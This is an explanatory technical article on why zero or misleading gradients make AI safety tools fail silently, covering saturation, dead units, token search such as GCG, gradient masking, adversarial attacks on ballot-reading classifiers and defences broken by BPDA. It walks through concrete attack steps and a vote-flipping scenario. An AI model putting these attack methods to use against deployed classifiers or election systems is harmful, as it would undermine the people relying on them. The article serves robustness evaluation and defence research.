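# Zero gradients and AI safety tools: saturation, dead units, discrete tokens and threshold behaviour

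## What a gradient measures and when it is zero

A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each input, activation or weight changes very slightly. Engineers use gradients to train neural networks. Many AI safety tools also use them to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, estimate which words or pixels produced an answer, or adjust a model's behaviour after training. All of these tools can go wrong where slight changes have little or no effect on the output but large ones do. The gradient there is zero or close to it, and the result can be mistaken for evidence that there is nothing to find.

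### From tokens and pixels to probabilities

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers. An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. For text, software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a language model. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them, so every token position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. The numbers inside the network at any point are its activations. The layers multiply these by adjustable numbers called weights, and training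 consists of setting the weights.

Multiplication by weights and addition can only produce straight lines, so a network also applies bent functions. A popular one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A unit, or neuron, is a weighted sum followed by a bent function.

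The network's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as each label in an image classifier or each vocabulary token in a language model. Logits can be any number, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of answer i, its probability is p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by ten keeps the ranking the same but raises the first probability to 0.99995. A network can therefore become extremely confident without changing any of its decisions.

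### Slopes and larger moves

For a function with one input, the gradient is the slope of its graph. A network has thousands or billions of quantities that someone might change, and its gradient contains a slope for each one, with the others held fixed. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes all these slopes in a single pass from the output back through the layers. Direct trial is much slower, because measuring how much each of N tokens contributes to a score requires replacing the tokens one at a time and running the model N times. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) avoids these repeated runs for reward models, which grade the answers of other models. It estimates the effect of every replacement from one backward pass, by multiplying each token's slopes by the difference between its embedding and a stand-in for "no token".

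The shortcut assumes that the function continues in a straight line. Take f(x) = min(1, x), which equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 3 the slope is 0. Moving x from 3 to 0 changes the output by 1, but the gradient estimate of that change is 0 × 3 = 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that plain gradients lack a property called sensitivity, which says that if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature should receive a nonzero score.

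The zero slope at x = 3 is correct. Slight changes to x there leave the output at 1 because the point lies in a flat region. A flat region is a set of inputs, activations or weights in which slight changes leave the output almost unchanged, though a larger change may alter it. It is a mistake to infer from the slope at x = 3 what happens at x = 0.

Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the distance. For min(1, x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3 and the distance is 3, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. The score depends on the reference. If the reference is 2 instead, the score is 0, which is correct because the output is the same at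 2 and 3, but doesn't help someone who wanted a comparison with 0.

Another approach uses curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds a curvature term because the probability a language model gives to its next token can have a slope of exactly zero in some direction and still change after a finite step that way. This may help where a function bends gently, as in log(1 + e^x), a smoothed ReLU whose slope shrinks for very negative x without reaching zero. It would not help with min(1, x) at x = 3, where the slope is zero at all nearby points and the curvature is therefore zero too. The method also has a component that masks a token and runs the model again, which does not depend on slopes.

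### Four sources of flatness

#### Saturation

Saturation is the state of a smooth function pushed so far that its output barely moves. The slope of the sigmoid is

σ′(x) = σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)),

which is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.00005 at x = 10. Yet moving x from 10 to −10 takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0. Softmax behaves in the same way: the slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is p × (1 − p), so it vanishes as the network grows confident. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, treats saturation as a matter of local geometry, to which any purely local method is vulnerable.

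#### Dead units

ReLU has two straight pieces, and one of them is level:

ReLU′(x) = 0 for x < 0.

A dead ReLU unit outputs zero on every input, whereas a unit that is off for only some inputs can still learn from the others. Backpropagation computes the gradient for each incoming weight as a product of factors, one of which is the slope of the ReLU. In a dead unit that slope is always zero, so, as *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) notes, the incoming weights receive no gradient and the unit has difficulty recovering. A large enough change to those weights would switch the unit on again, but a zero gradient gives gradient descent no direction in which to change them. According to *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020), the unit can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes, which can happen as earlier layers keep learning.

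#### Discrete inputs

A pixel can become slightly brighter. A token cannot become slightly different, because no token lies between two tokens:

x ∈ {token 1, token 2, …, token V}, where V is the size of the vocabulary.

Token choices are discrete, so the output has no gradient with respect to them, which is different from having a gradient of zero. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains the usual workaround. Looking up row i of the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A multiplication has a gradient, so software can compute how the output would change if that list moved slightly towards another token. The moved list wouldn't correspond to any text, but the gradients can still serve as hints. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used prompt search, uses them to shortlist token swaps and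 then tests the swaps by running the model.

#### Hard thresholds

A hard threshold is a rule that switches its output at a cut-off:

H(x) = 0 for x < 0 and H(x) = 1 for x > 0.

A step function has zero slope on both sides of its cut-off and no defined slope at the cut-off itself. Rounding has many such steps. Both 2.4 and 2.1 round to 2, and the zero slope at 2.4 doesn't show that the output jumps at 2.5. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, list comparisons, indexing, sorting and picking the largest items among the common operations with the same problem. It also arises when engineers train networks with weights rounded to a few bits to save memory. Yang and Aamodt (2025) note in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* that backpropagation through the rounding step gives a gradient of zero, so the weights would never change.

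### Exactly zero, tiny, or pointing the wrong way

How much harm a flat region does depends on how the tool uses the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, looks for a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong. In its common form, it repeatedly shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so a slope of 0.000001 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 1, but a slope of exactly 0 does not move it.

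Computers store numbers with limited precision, and this is how a tiny slope becomes an exact zero. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct answer y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient with respect to the input x as

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i,

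where ∇z_i stands for the slopes of logit i with respect to each pixel. When p_y is almost 1, all the other probabilities are almost 0 and every term shrinks towards nothing. In exact arithmetic something would remain, but the computer rounds it away. Croce and Hein took a published classifier whose gradient had vanished at almost every pixel, so that PGD was ineffective, and divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Division by a constant changes no decision, yet it gave PGD something to work with, and the measured robustness became much more accurate.

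The same effect has misled researchers studying training. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, 2026) re-examined a report that networks suddenly become resistant to attack if training continues long after they have fitted their data. Under PGD, the networks did appear to become resistant. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they then rescaled the logits so that no two differed by more than 20, and repeated the attack. Most of the resistance disappeared in small networks trained on handwritten digits, and almost none remained in a larger network trained on colour photographs. Doubling the numerical precision from 32 to 64 bits during training removed the effect in the small networks but only postponed it in the larger one, whose logits soon grew too large for 64 bits as well.

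For other tools, even a tiny slope causes problems. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so it learns very little when slopes are tiny. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, divides by a running measure of the gradient's size, so it can take full steps even when slopes are tiny. Van den Beemt and his co-authors found that this could also make training unstable. Attribution has no such correction, so a token with a tiny slope ranks below one with a modest slope, even if removing the lower-ranked token would change the answer completely.

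A gradient can also be reasonably large but point in the wrong direction. One source of such gradients is the straight-through estimator, a method for hard thresholds that runs the step function unchanged but replaces it with a smooth function when computing gradients. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) attributes the method to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and describes it as biased, with the correct sign guaranteed for a single layer of units but not for more layers. Yang and Aamodt think it is mostly accurate but occasionally gets the direction wrong. Defences against attack can also produce gradients that point the wrong way. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner discuss in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*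 (2018).

Cardoso and his co-authors swapped tokens to find prompts that strongly excite a chosen direction in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded how the gradient had ranked the swaps that helped. Among swaps shortlisted by the gradient, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. Among swaps drawn from the model's predictions, many helpful ones had poor ranks, and those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient therefore gave some information about which swaps would help, but it was very noisy.

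Researchers can count the exact zeros in a gradient and can often recover a very small gradient by rescaling. A gradient that points in the wrong direction is harder to spot because its values look normal. To detect it, they have to change the input and compare the actual effect on the output with the effect calculated from the gradient.

### Which gradient each tool uses

| Tool | Output it tracks | What it changes slightly |
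|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Loss on the correct answer, or on an answer the attacker wants | The input |
| Adversarial training | Loss on the correct answer | The input, to build an attack; then the weights, to resist it |
| Attribution | A logit or probability | The input or an internal activation |
| Learned steering | Loss on the desired behaviour | A vector added to the activations |
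| Fine-tuning | Loss on example answers | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Expected reward | The weights |

Adversarial training trains a model to behave correctly on inputs found by an attack, so the model cannot learn from inputs that the attack misses. Attribution on activations includes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input. Reinforcement learning usually uses the policy gradient, which estimates the slopes from answers that the model happens to produce.

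These tools differentiate with respect to different things, so a zero gradient in one place does not necessarily affect them all. A dead unit's incoming weights stop learning, but the gradient with respect to the input may still be usable because the input also affects the output through other units.

Some tools that work on activations need no gradient. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It can be learned by gradient descent, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes a simpler method that records the activations on two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts one average from the other. To make a model answer in German, Akar paired German questions and answers with their English versions. Flat regions do not affect the subtraction, but they can still matter afterwards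 if the model does not respond to the vector at the chosen strength.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting these weights may involve gradients, but they are gradients of the probe's own error. The fitted probe uses no gradient of the model, so a zero gradient in the model does not prevent it from giving a reading. Probes fail for other reasons. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational: a property may be readable from the activations even if the model does not use it. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanied the property in the examples used to fit it.

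### Silent failure

A tool fails silently when it misses something real but returns an ordinary-looking result, such as a score of zero or "no attack found". Other failures are easier to notice. Users know something went wrong when a program stops with an error message. Noise is often visible too. In deep networks, the slopes can vary so quickly from one input to the next that a map of important pixels looks like static, which few people would trust.

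In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several small networks by hand, so that there was no doubt about how they worked. One of them reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It makes no mistakes, and its answer depends on the brackets in the string, but it relies on a heavily saturated S-shaped function. Three gradient-based attribution methods, including integrated gradients, gave every bracket a score of zero.

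A second network of Hao's decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. When Hao asked which letters had influenced the logit for "no", the scores were again all zero. This time they were correct, because that logit was the same for every input. Nothing in the two all-zero maps shows which one is correct. In a trained network, where nobody knows the answer beforehand, someone would have to change the input and watch the output to find out. Integrated gradients offers a partial check, because its scores should add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the reference input. If the scores add up to zero but the outputs differ, the calculation has missed something.

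There are two kinds of remedy for zero gradients. Relaxation replaces a discrete or stepped problem with a smooth one that has usable gradients. Gradient-free search tries different inputs and compares the results.

Paulus and his co-authors relax the step function into σ(x/τ), where τ sets how gradual the step is. A small τ stays close to the original function but brings back the flat regions, while a large τ gives better slopes but a less accurate approximation. Gradient-free methods avoid this trade-off by running the real model, but they have to run it many times. Yang and Aamodt applied a gradient-free method to weights and combined it with straight-through gradients. On a small digit-reading network, their hybrid needed 796 times less computation than the purely gradient-free method to reach the same loss.

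## Ballot readers whose gradients round to exactly zero

Most US voters fill in a small oval, or bubble, on a paper ballot. A machine called a tabulator scans the ballot and decides which bubbles are marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to do this and attacked them to find out whether a dishonest ballot printer could make an empty bubble count as a vote. Standard attacks failed on some of the classifiers, even when the attacks could change the whole image freely. These classifiers were saturated, meaning they were so confident that the computer rounded their gradients to zero.

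### Bubbles, classifiers and close races

The team built four datasets of images measuring 40 by 50 pixels. Gray-B contains 42,679 greyscale bubbles, 35,429 of them blank and 7,250 filled. Gray-C adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial patterns that lie close to the border between a mark and a blank. RGB-B and RGB-C are the colour versions.

The six models range from 2,001 adjustable numbers to about 57 million. The smallest is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which takes a weighted sum of the pixels. SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. CaiT and Twins are vision transformers. As far as the team knows, no real tabulator uses any of them. All except the SVM trained on Gray-C read more than 99.9% of clean bubbles correctly.

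An attack on such a model can matter even if it rarely works. Suppose 45% of voters choose candidate A, 43% choose B, and 12% leave the race blank, about the same share as in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020. The printer adds a faint pattern to B's bubble on every ballot, and the tabulator reads one in ten of these bubbles as marked. B gains 1.2% of the total from blank ballots. One in ten ballots for A appears to contain two votes, so the machine returns it to the voter. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, A loses 1.35% of the total, and B wins by 44.2% to 43.65%. Mahmood and colleagues do this calculation with slightly different vote shares, which don't add up to 100%, and B also wins. For comparison, they cite a leading defence for photograph classifiers that still lets 29% of attacks through.

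### Projected gradient descent

The team first used PGD. In full, the attacker chooses a limit ε on how far any pixel may move and a smaller step size α, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, often with a little random noise added.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Use backpropagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel.
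4. Move each pixel by α, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value or left the valid range.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In the notation of Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, one round is

x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y))),

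where Proj stands for the pulling back in step 5. If every slope is exactly zero at the first step, the image stays where it is, and all later steps compute the same zeros. A random start can help if the noise happens to carry the image out of the flat region, but Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients so common that they did not consider this a dependable solution.

They ran 20 steps of 0.00155 with a limit of 0.031, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The test images were 500 marks and 500 non-marks that the model had classified correctly, and the team counted a gradient as zero only if its largest entry was exactly 0.0. On clean bubbles, ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B had a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 images. SimpleCNN had a zero gradient for all 500 marks but no non-marks, and the SVM had no zero gradients.

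### How the gradient becomes zero

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class, z_o the logit of the other class, and m = z_y − z_o. Softmax gives the probabilities

p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) and p_o = e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)).

The cross-entropy loss becomes log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the other):

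∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1 and ∂L/∂z_o = p_o.

These two numbers are equal and opposite in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they become exactly 0 at very different gaps, because 32-bit numbers are spaced about 0.0000001 apart just above 1 and far more finely near 0. The sum 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 once e^(−m) falls below 2^(−24), which happens at m = 24 × ln 2 ≈ 16.6. From there on, p_y is exactly 1 and the slope for the correct class is exactly 0. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the same threshold, along with 5.5 for a common 16-bit format and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

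The slope for the other class stays above zero at much larger gaps, because the computer doesn't have to add e^(−m) to 1 and keep the difference. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2^(−149), so p_o rounds to zero only at a gap of about 103. Between 87 and 103, p_o is "subnormal", meaning the computer stores it with fewer digits. Some hardware and software replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time, and p_o then becomes zero at 87.

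A top probability that rounds to 1 is therefore not enough to stop PGD, as the ballot results confirm. For SimpleCNN trained on Gray-B, the average probabilities on non-marks were 1.4 × 10^(−21) and 1.0. The first corresponds to a gap of about 48, far above 16.6, yet none of the 500 images had a zero gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues also compared two swatches that look alike. ResNet-20 gave one of them logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, and its gradient was not zero. The other had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The team attributes the zero to two effects: the larger exponential absorbs the smaller one when they are added, and the ratio between them is too small for a 32-bit number. Absorption also occurs at a gap of 36.6, so it cannot explain why only one gradient was zero. The ratio can, although at a gap of 97.8 it is about 3 × 10^(−43), which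 a 32-bit number can still represent as a subnormal. Since the team saw the zero already at the softmax layer, the software or hardware most likely discarded subnormal numbers.

They also point to TensorFloat-32, a faster format that the PyTorch library uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia chips. It keeps only 10 bits after the leading digit, so it rounds each number by up to one part in 2,000. But it has the same range of exponents as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it does not round tiny values to zero any sooner. It can shift the logits a little and push a borderline image past the threshold, but it is unlikely to turn a gap of 40 into one of 100.

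When the gap between the logits is between 16.6 and 87, PGD uses only the part of the gradient that raises the wrong logit, not the part that lowers the correct one. This probably makes little difference for the ballot readers, because their two logits are nearly negatives of each other, so changing a pixel to raise one should usually lower the other.

The logits grow so large because a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling them up. Clean bubbles are easy to classify, so training reaches this stage early. Swatches delay it, so ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C had zero gradients for only 179 of the 1,000 clean bubbles.

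### A loss on differences of logits

The remedy is to leave out softmax when attacking. Croce and Hein had proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator compares the correct class with its strongest rival. The denominator ensures that multiplying all logits by the same number changes nothing. It also requires at least three classes, and a ballot reader has two, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator:

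L = z_o − z_y.

The difference between the two logits has slopes of 1 and −1 with respect to them, however large the gap. Dropping the denominator does little harm to an attack that uses only the signs of the slopes.

With two classes, the exact cross-entropy gradient is p_o × (∇z_o − ∇z_y), which is the gradient of the new loss multiplied by a positive number. In exact arithmetic, the two losses would therefore push each pixel in the same direction, so large differences between their results suggest that rounding is the cause.

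The team compared them using APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each model trained on Gray-C. The digital columns cover marks and non-marks, with limits of 8/255 (about 0.031, at which the team judged the changes invisible on screen) and 255/255 (no limit). The last column covers 500 blank bubbles after printing and scanning, with a limit of 16/255, at which the team judged the changes invisible on paper.

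| Model | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Logit difference, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, no limit | Logit difference, no limit | Logit difference, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SimpleCNN | 17.5 | 17.6 | 50.0 | 100 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 0 | 54.7 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 69.6 | 100 | 35.6 | 100 | 3.8 |
| CaiT | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 86.4 |
| Twins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.6 |

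With cross-entropy, ResNet-20 appears safer when the attacker may change the image more. It can't be, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. This pattern is a well-known sign of masked gradients. SimpleCNN's score also fits the explanation. In the PGD experiment, 498 of its 500 marks had a zero gradient at the first step, and the cross-entropy attack left 49.8% of the images correctly classified at limits of 32/255 and 64/255.

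The results for Gray-B are more surprising. The cross-entropy attack never fooled ResNet-20 at any limit. The logit-difference attack fooled it on every image with no limit and on half of them at 64/255, but on none at 8/255, which is about the limit in the zero-gradient experiment. So "no attack found" was probably correct at 8/255, although a PGD run that never moved a pixel provided no evidence for it.

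The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's signs. According to the paper, this method, using cross-entropy, fooled the Gray-B ResNet-20 on every image at the largest limit. It could not have done so if the gradient were exactly zero, so the set-up must have differed somehow from that of the PGD experiment.

Printing removed much of the attack's effect. Before printing, the logit-difference attack at 16/255 made all six models read every blank bubble as marked. But a laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which spoils fine detail, and the team then passed the scans through a network that removes noise. The attack took neither step into account, so one designed for both might do more damage. Some of the remaining errors were not due to the attack, since after printing the SVM misread 15.2% of unaltered blank bubbles and ResNet-20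 misread 0.6%.

The SVM and CaiT were the most vulnerable models on printed ballots. On screen, attacks using either loss had worked equally well against them, so their vulnerability did not depend on the new loss. The new loss did matter for the convolutional networks, whose apparent robustness on screen was partly or wholly an artefact.

There are other ways to repair the gradient. Barron and colleagues compute the slope for the correct class as −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)), which avoids subtracting 1 from a number close to 1. This restores the missing half of the gradient up to a gap of about 88, but would not help the swatch, whose gap is 97.8. Switching to 64-bit numbers would, because p_o then stays above zero up to a gap of more than 700. Van den Beemt and colleagues point out that all of backpropagation has to run at the higher precision in such cases, whereas absorption requires it only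 for the loss and its slopes at the logits. Yu and colleagues instead divide the logits by the gap between the top two and then apply cross-entropy. They object that difference losses ignore all but a few classes, which is a fair point for a classifier with 100 classes but irrelevant to one with two.

### Defensive distillation

Zero gradients had already misled researchers a decade earlier. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that relies on a softmax with an adjustable temperature T:

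p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

The idea was that probabilities contain more information than bare labels. A badly written 7 might be labelled 60% 7 and 40% 1, and a network that learns these probabilities should fit the data less tightly and respond more smoothly to small changes. One attack changes up to 112 pixel values to produce a chosen wrong answer. At T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs, with little change in accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive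 Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. The average gradient was below 10^(−40) for 8 of the 10,000 test photographs without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as confirmation that the network had become less sensitive to its input, but they were computing in 32-bit numbers, where 10^(−40) is already subnormal, meaning too small to store at full precision.

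*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a simpler explanation. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature T of 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. These large logits remain when T returns to 1. A gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 500, and e^(−500) is so small that it rounds to zero as a 32-bit number. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. They divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, made two smaller changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of digits against the distilled network, compared with 86% for the same attack on an ordinary network.

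In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked networks using a loss on differences of logits. The two-class ballot loss differs from theirs only in minor details. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, both digits and photographs. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network. Finally, they built images that fooled an ordinary network by a wide margin and showed them to a distilled one. When the margin was wide enough, nearly all the images fooled the distilled network too. This test doesn't use gradients from the defended network, so rounding can't affect it.

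Repairing the gradient did not make every attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. A version of the original attack that worked directly on logits also failed, because it gave equal weight to all classes. It would not change a pixel that helped the target class if the same change also raised the logit of a class that had no chance of being predicted. The loss therefore has to compare the right logits as well as avoid softmax.

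### Accidental and designed saturation

Papernot and his co-authors deliberately made gradients smaller, though they did not intend the rounding. In the ballot readers, the small gradients were themselves unintended. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers. The networks that van den Beemt and colleagues re-examined were also undefended. They first appeared in a 2024 paper, but nobody recognised the zero gradients behind their apparent robustness until 2026.

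Accidental saturation is easier to overlook, because people try to break a new defence, while an ordinary classifier that survives PGD may pass its test without further scrutiny. It is also less uniform. Distillation enlarges all logits by roughly a known factor, so an attacker can divide by it. In SimpleCNN, training saturated the outputs for marks but left usable gradients for non-marks, which can't be predicted from any single setting. A loss on logit differences works in both cases because it doesn't require knowing the factor.

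Accidental cases are probably most common where a network trains for a long time on an easy task. Barron and colleagues say such extreme gaps are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Van den Beemt and colleagues expect modern networks to avoid the problem under sufficiently strong attacks, partly because their layers rescale activations, which slows the growth of the logits. Neither claim covers softmaxes inside the network, such as those in attention layers, which can saturate even when the final probabilities do not.

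## Image defences that hid their gradients

The ballot readers lost their gradients by accident, but some defences for image classifiers are designed with a rounding step, a random step or a long internal loop that makes their gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and treat them as a special case of gradient masking, which also covers networks that learn during training to send gradient descent in the wrong direction.

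Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had tested them against a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier, its weights and the defence, but not the random numbers the defence will draw. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and by their own count Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The last column gives the accuracy that remained under their attacks.

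| Defence | Problem with the gradients | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
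| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For cascade training the limit was 0.015, and for input transformations and Defense-GAN the limit was on the average change across the image. Because of these differences, the rows do not rank the defences.

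Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how far an image lies from its neighbours, differs from the other methods in this section. Its inventors proposed it for detecting attacks, not as a defence. Breaking it required no repair of the gradients, because it failed to detect attack images that the unprotected classifier misclassified with high confidence.

### Rounding, randomness and long loops

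Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because of a hard threshold. Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit has its own hard threshold, so the designers built an attack for their encoding. The model's accuracy under this attack was 50%, or 80% if they also trained it on the images the attack produced. But images made to fool a different model, using no gradients from the defended one, reduced the 80% to 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, which is lower than PGD training achieves without the encoding. Training against a weak attack had not protected the model from a stronger one.

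Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units in each layer, so a gradient computed in one run may not apply to the next. The original tests of this defence used only single-step attacks.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the chain. Fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10^(−15), and fifty slopes of 1.5 to about 600 million. PixelDefend has such a chain because, before classification, it uses a generative model to replace the image, pixel by pixel, with a similar one that has a higher probability under the model. The PixelDefend paper reported an accuracy of 46% and dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole system as impractical.

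### Recovering a usable gradient

#### Replacing the blocked step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) extends the straight-through estimator to any blocked step in a defence. Let g be the preprocessor and f the classifier. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Compute g(x), then f(g(x)), using the real defence.
2. Use backpropagation to find the slopes of f at the point g(x).
3. Carry these slopes back to x through a smooth stand-in that resembles g.
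4. Move the pixels as in PGD, and repeat.

If g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1. The result is the straight-through estimator:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

Suppose an image has a single pixel, g rounds its brightness to the nearest quarter, and the classifier answers "cat" whenever the score s = 0.6 − g(x) is positive. At x = 0.45, the brightness rounds to 0.5 and s is 0.1, so the answer is "cat". The true slope is −1 × 0 = 0, so PGD does not move the pixel. The straight-through slope treats the slope of g as 1, which gives −1 × 1 = −1, so the attacker raises the brightness to lower the score. In steps of 0.05, the pixel moves to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which all round to 0.5 and leave the score unchanged. The next step takes it to 0.65, which rounds to 0.75, so the score falls to −0.15 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

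The attack made no visible progress for three steps, and such stalls are one reason BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. The example also shows why the real defence has to run in step 1. An attacker who ignored the rounding throughout would accept a brightness of 0.61, where 0.6 − x is negative, but the real system rounds 0.61 to 0.5 and still outputs "cat". Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well against thermometer encoding and not at all against PixelDefend.

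The straight-through version defeated two of the input transformations, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. But a better stand-in can make the attack much stronger. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence that compresses and restores each image with a neural network called Hyperprior. With perturbations limited to 4/255, PGD with the true gradient left accuracy at 78.8%. The straight-through estimator reduced it to 10.9%, and a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior reduced it to 1.0%.

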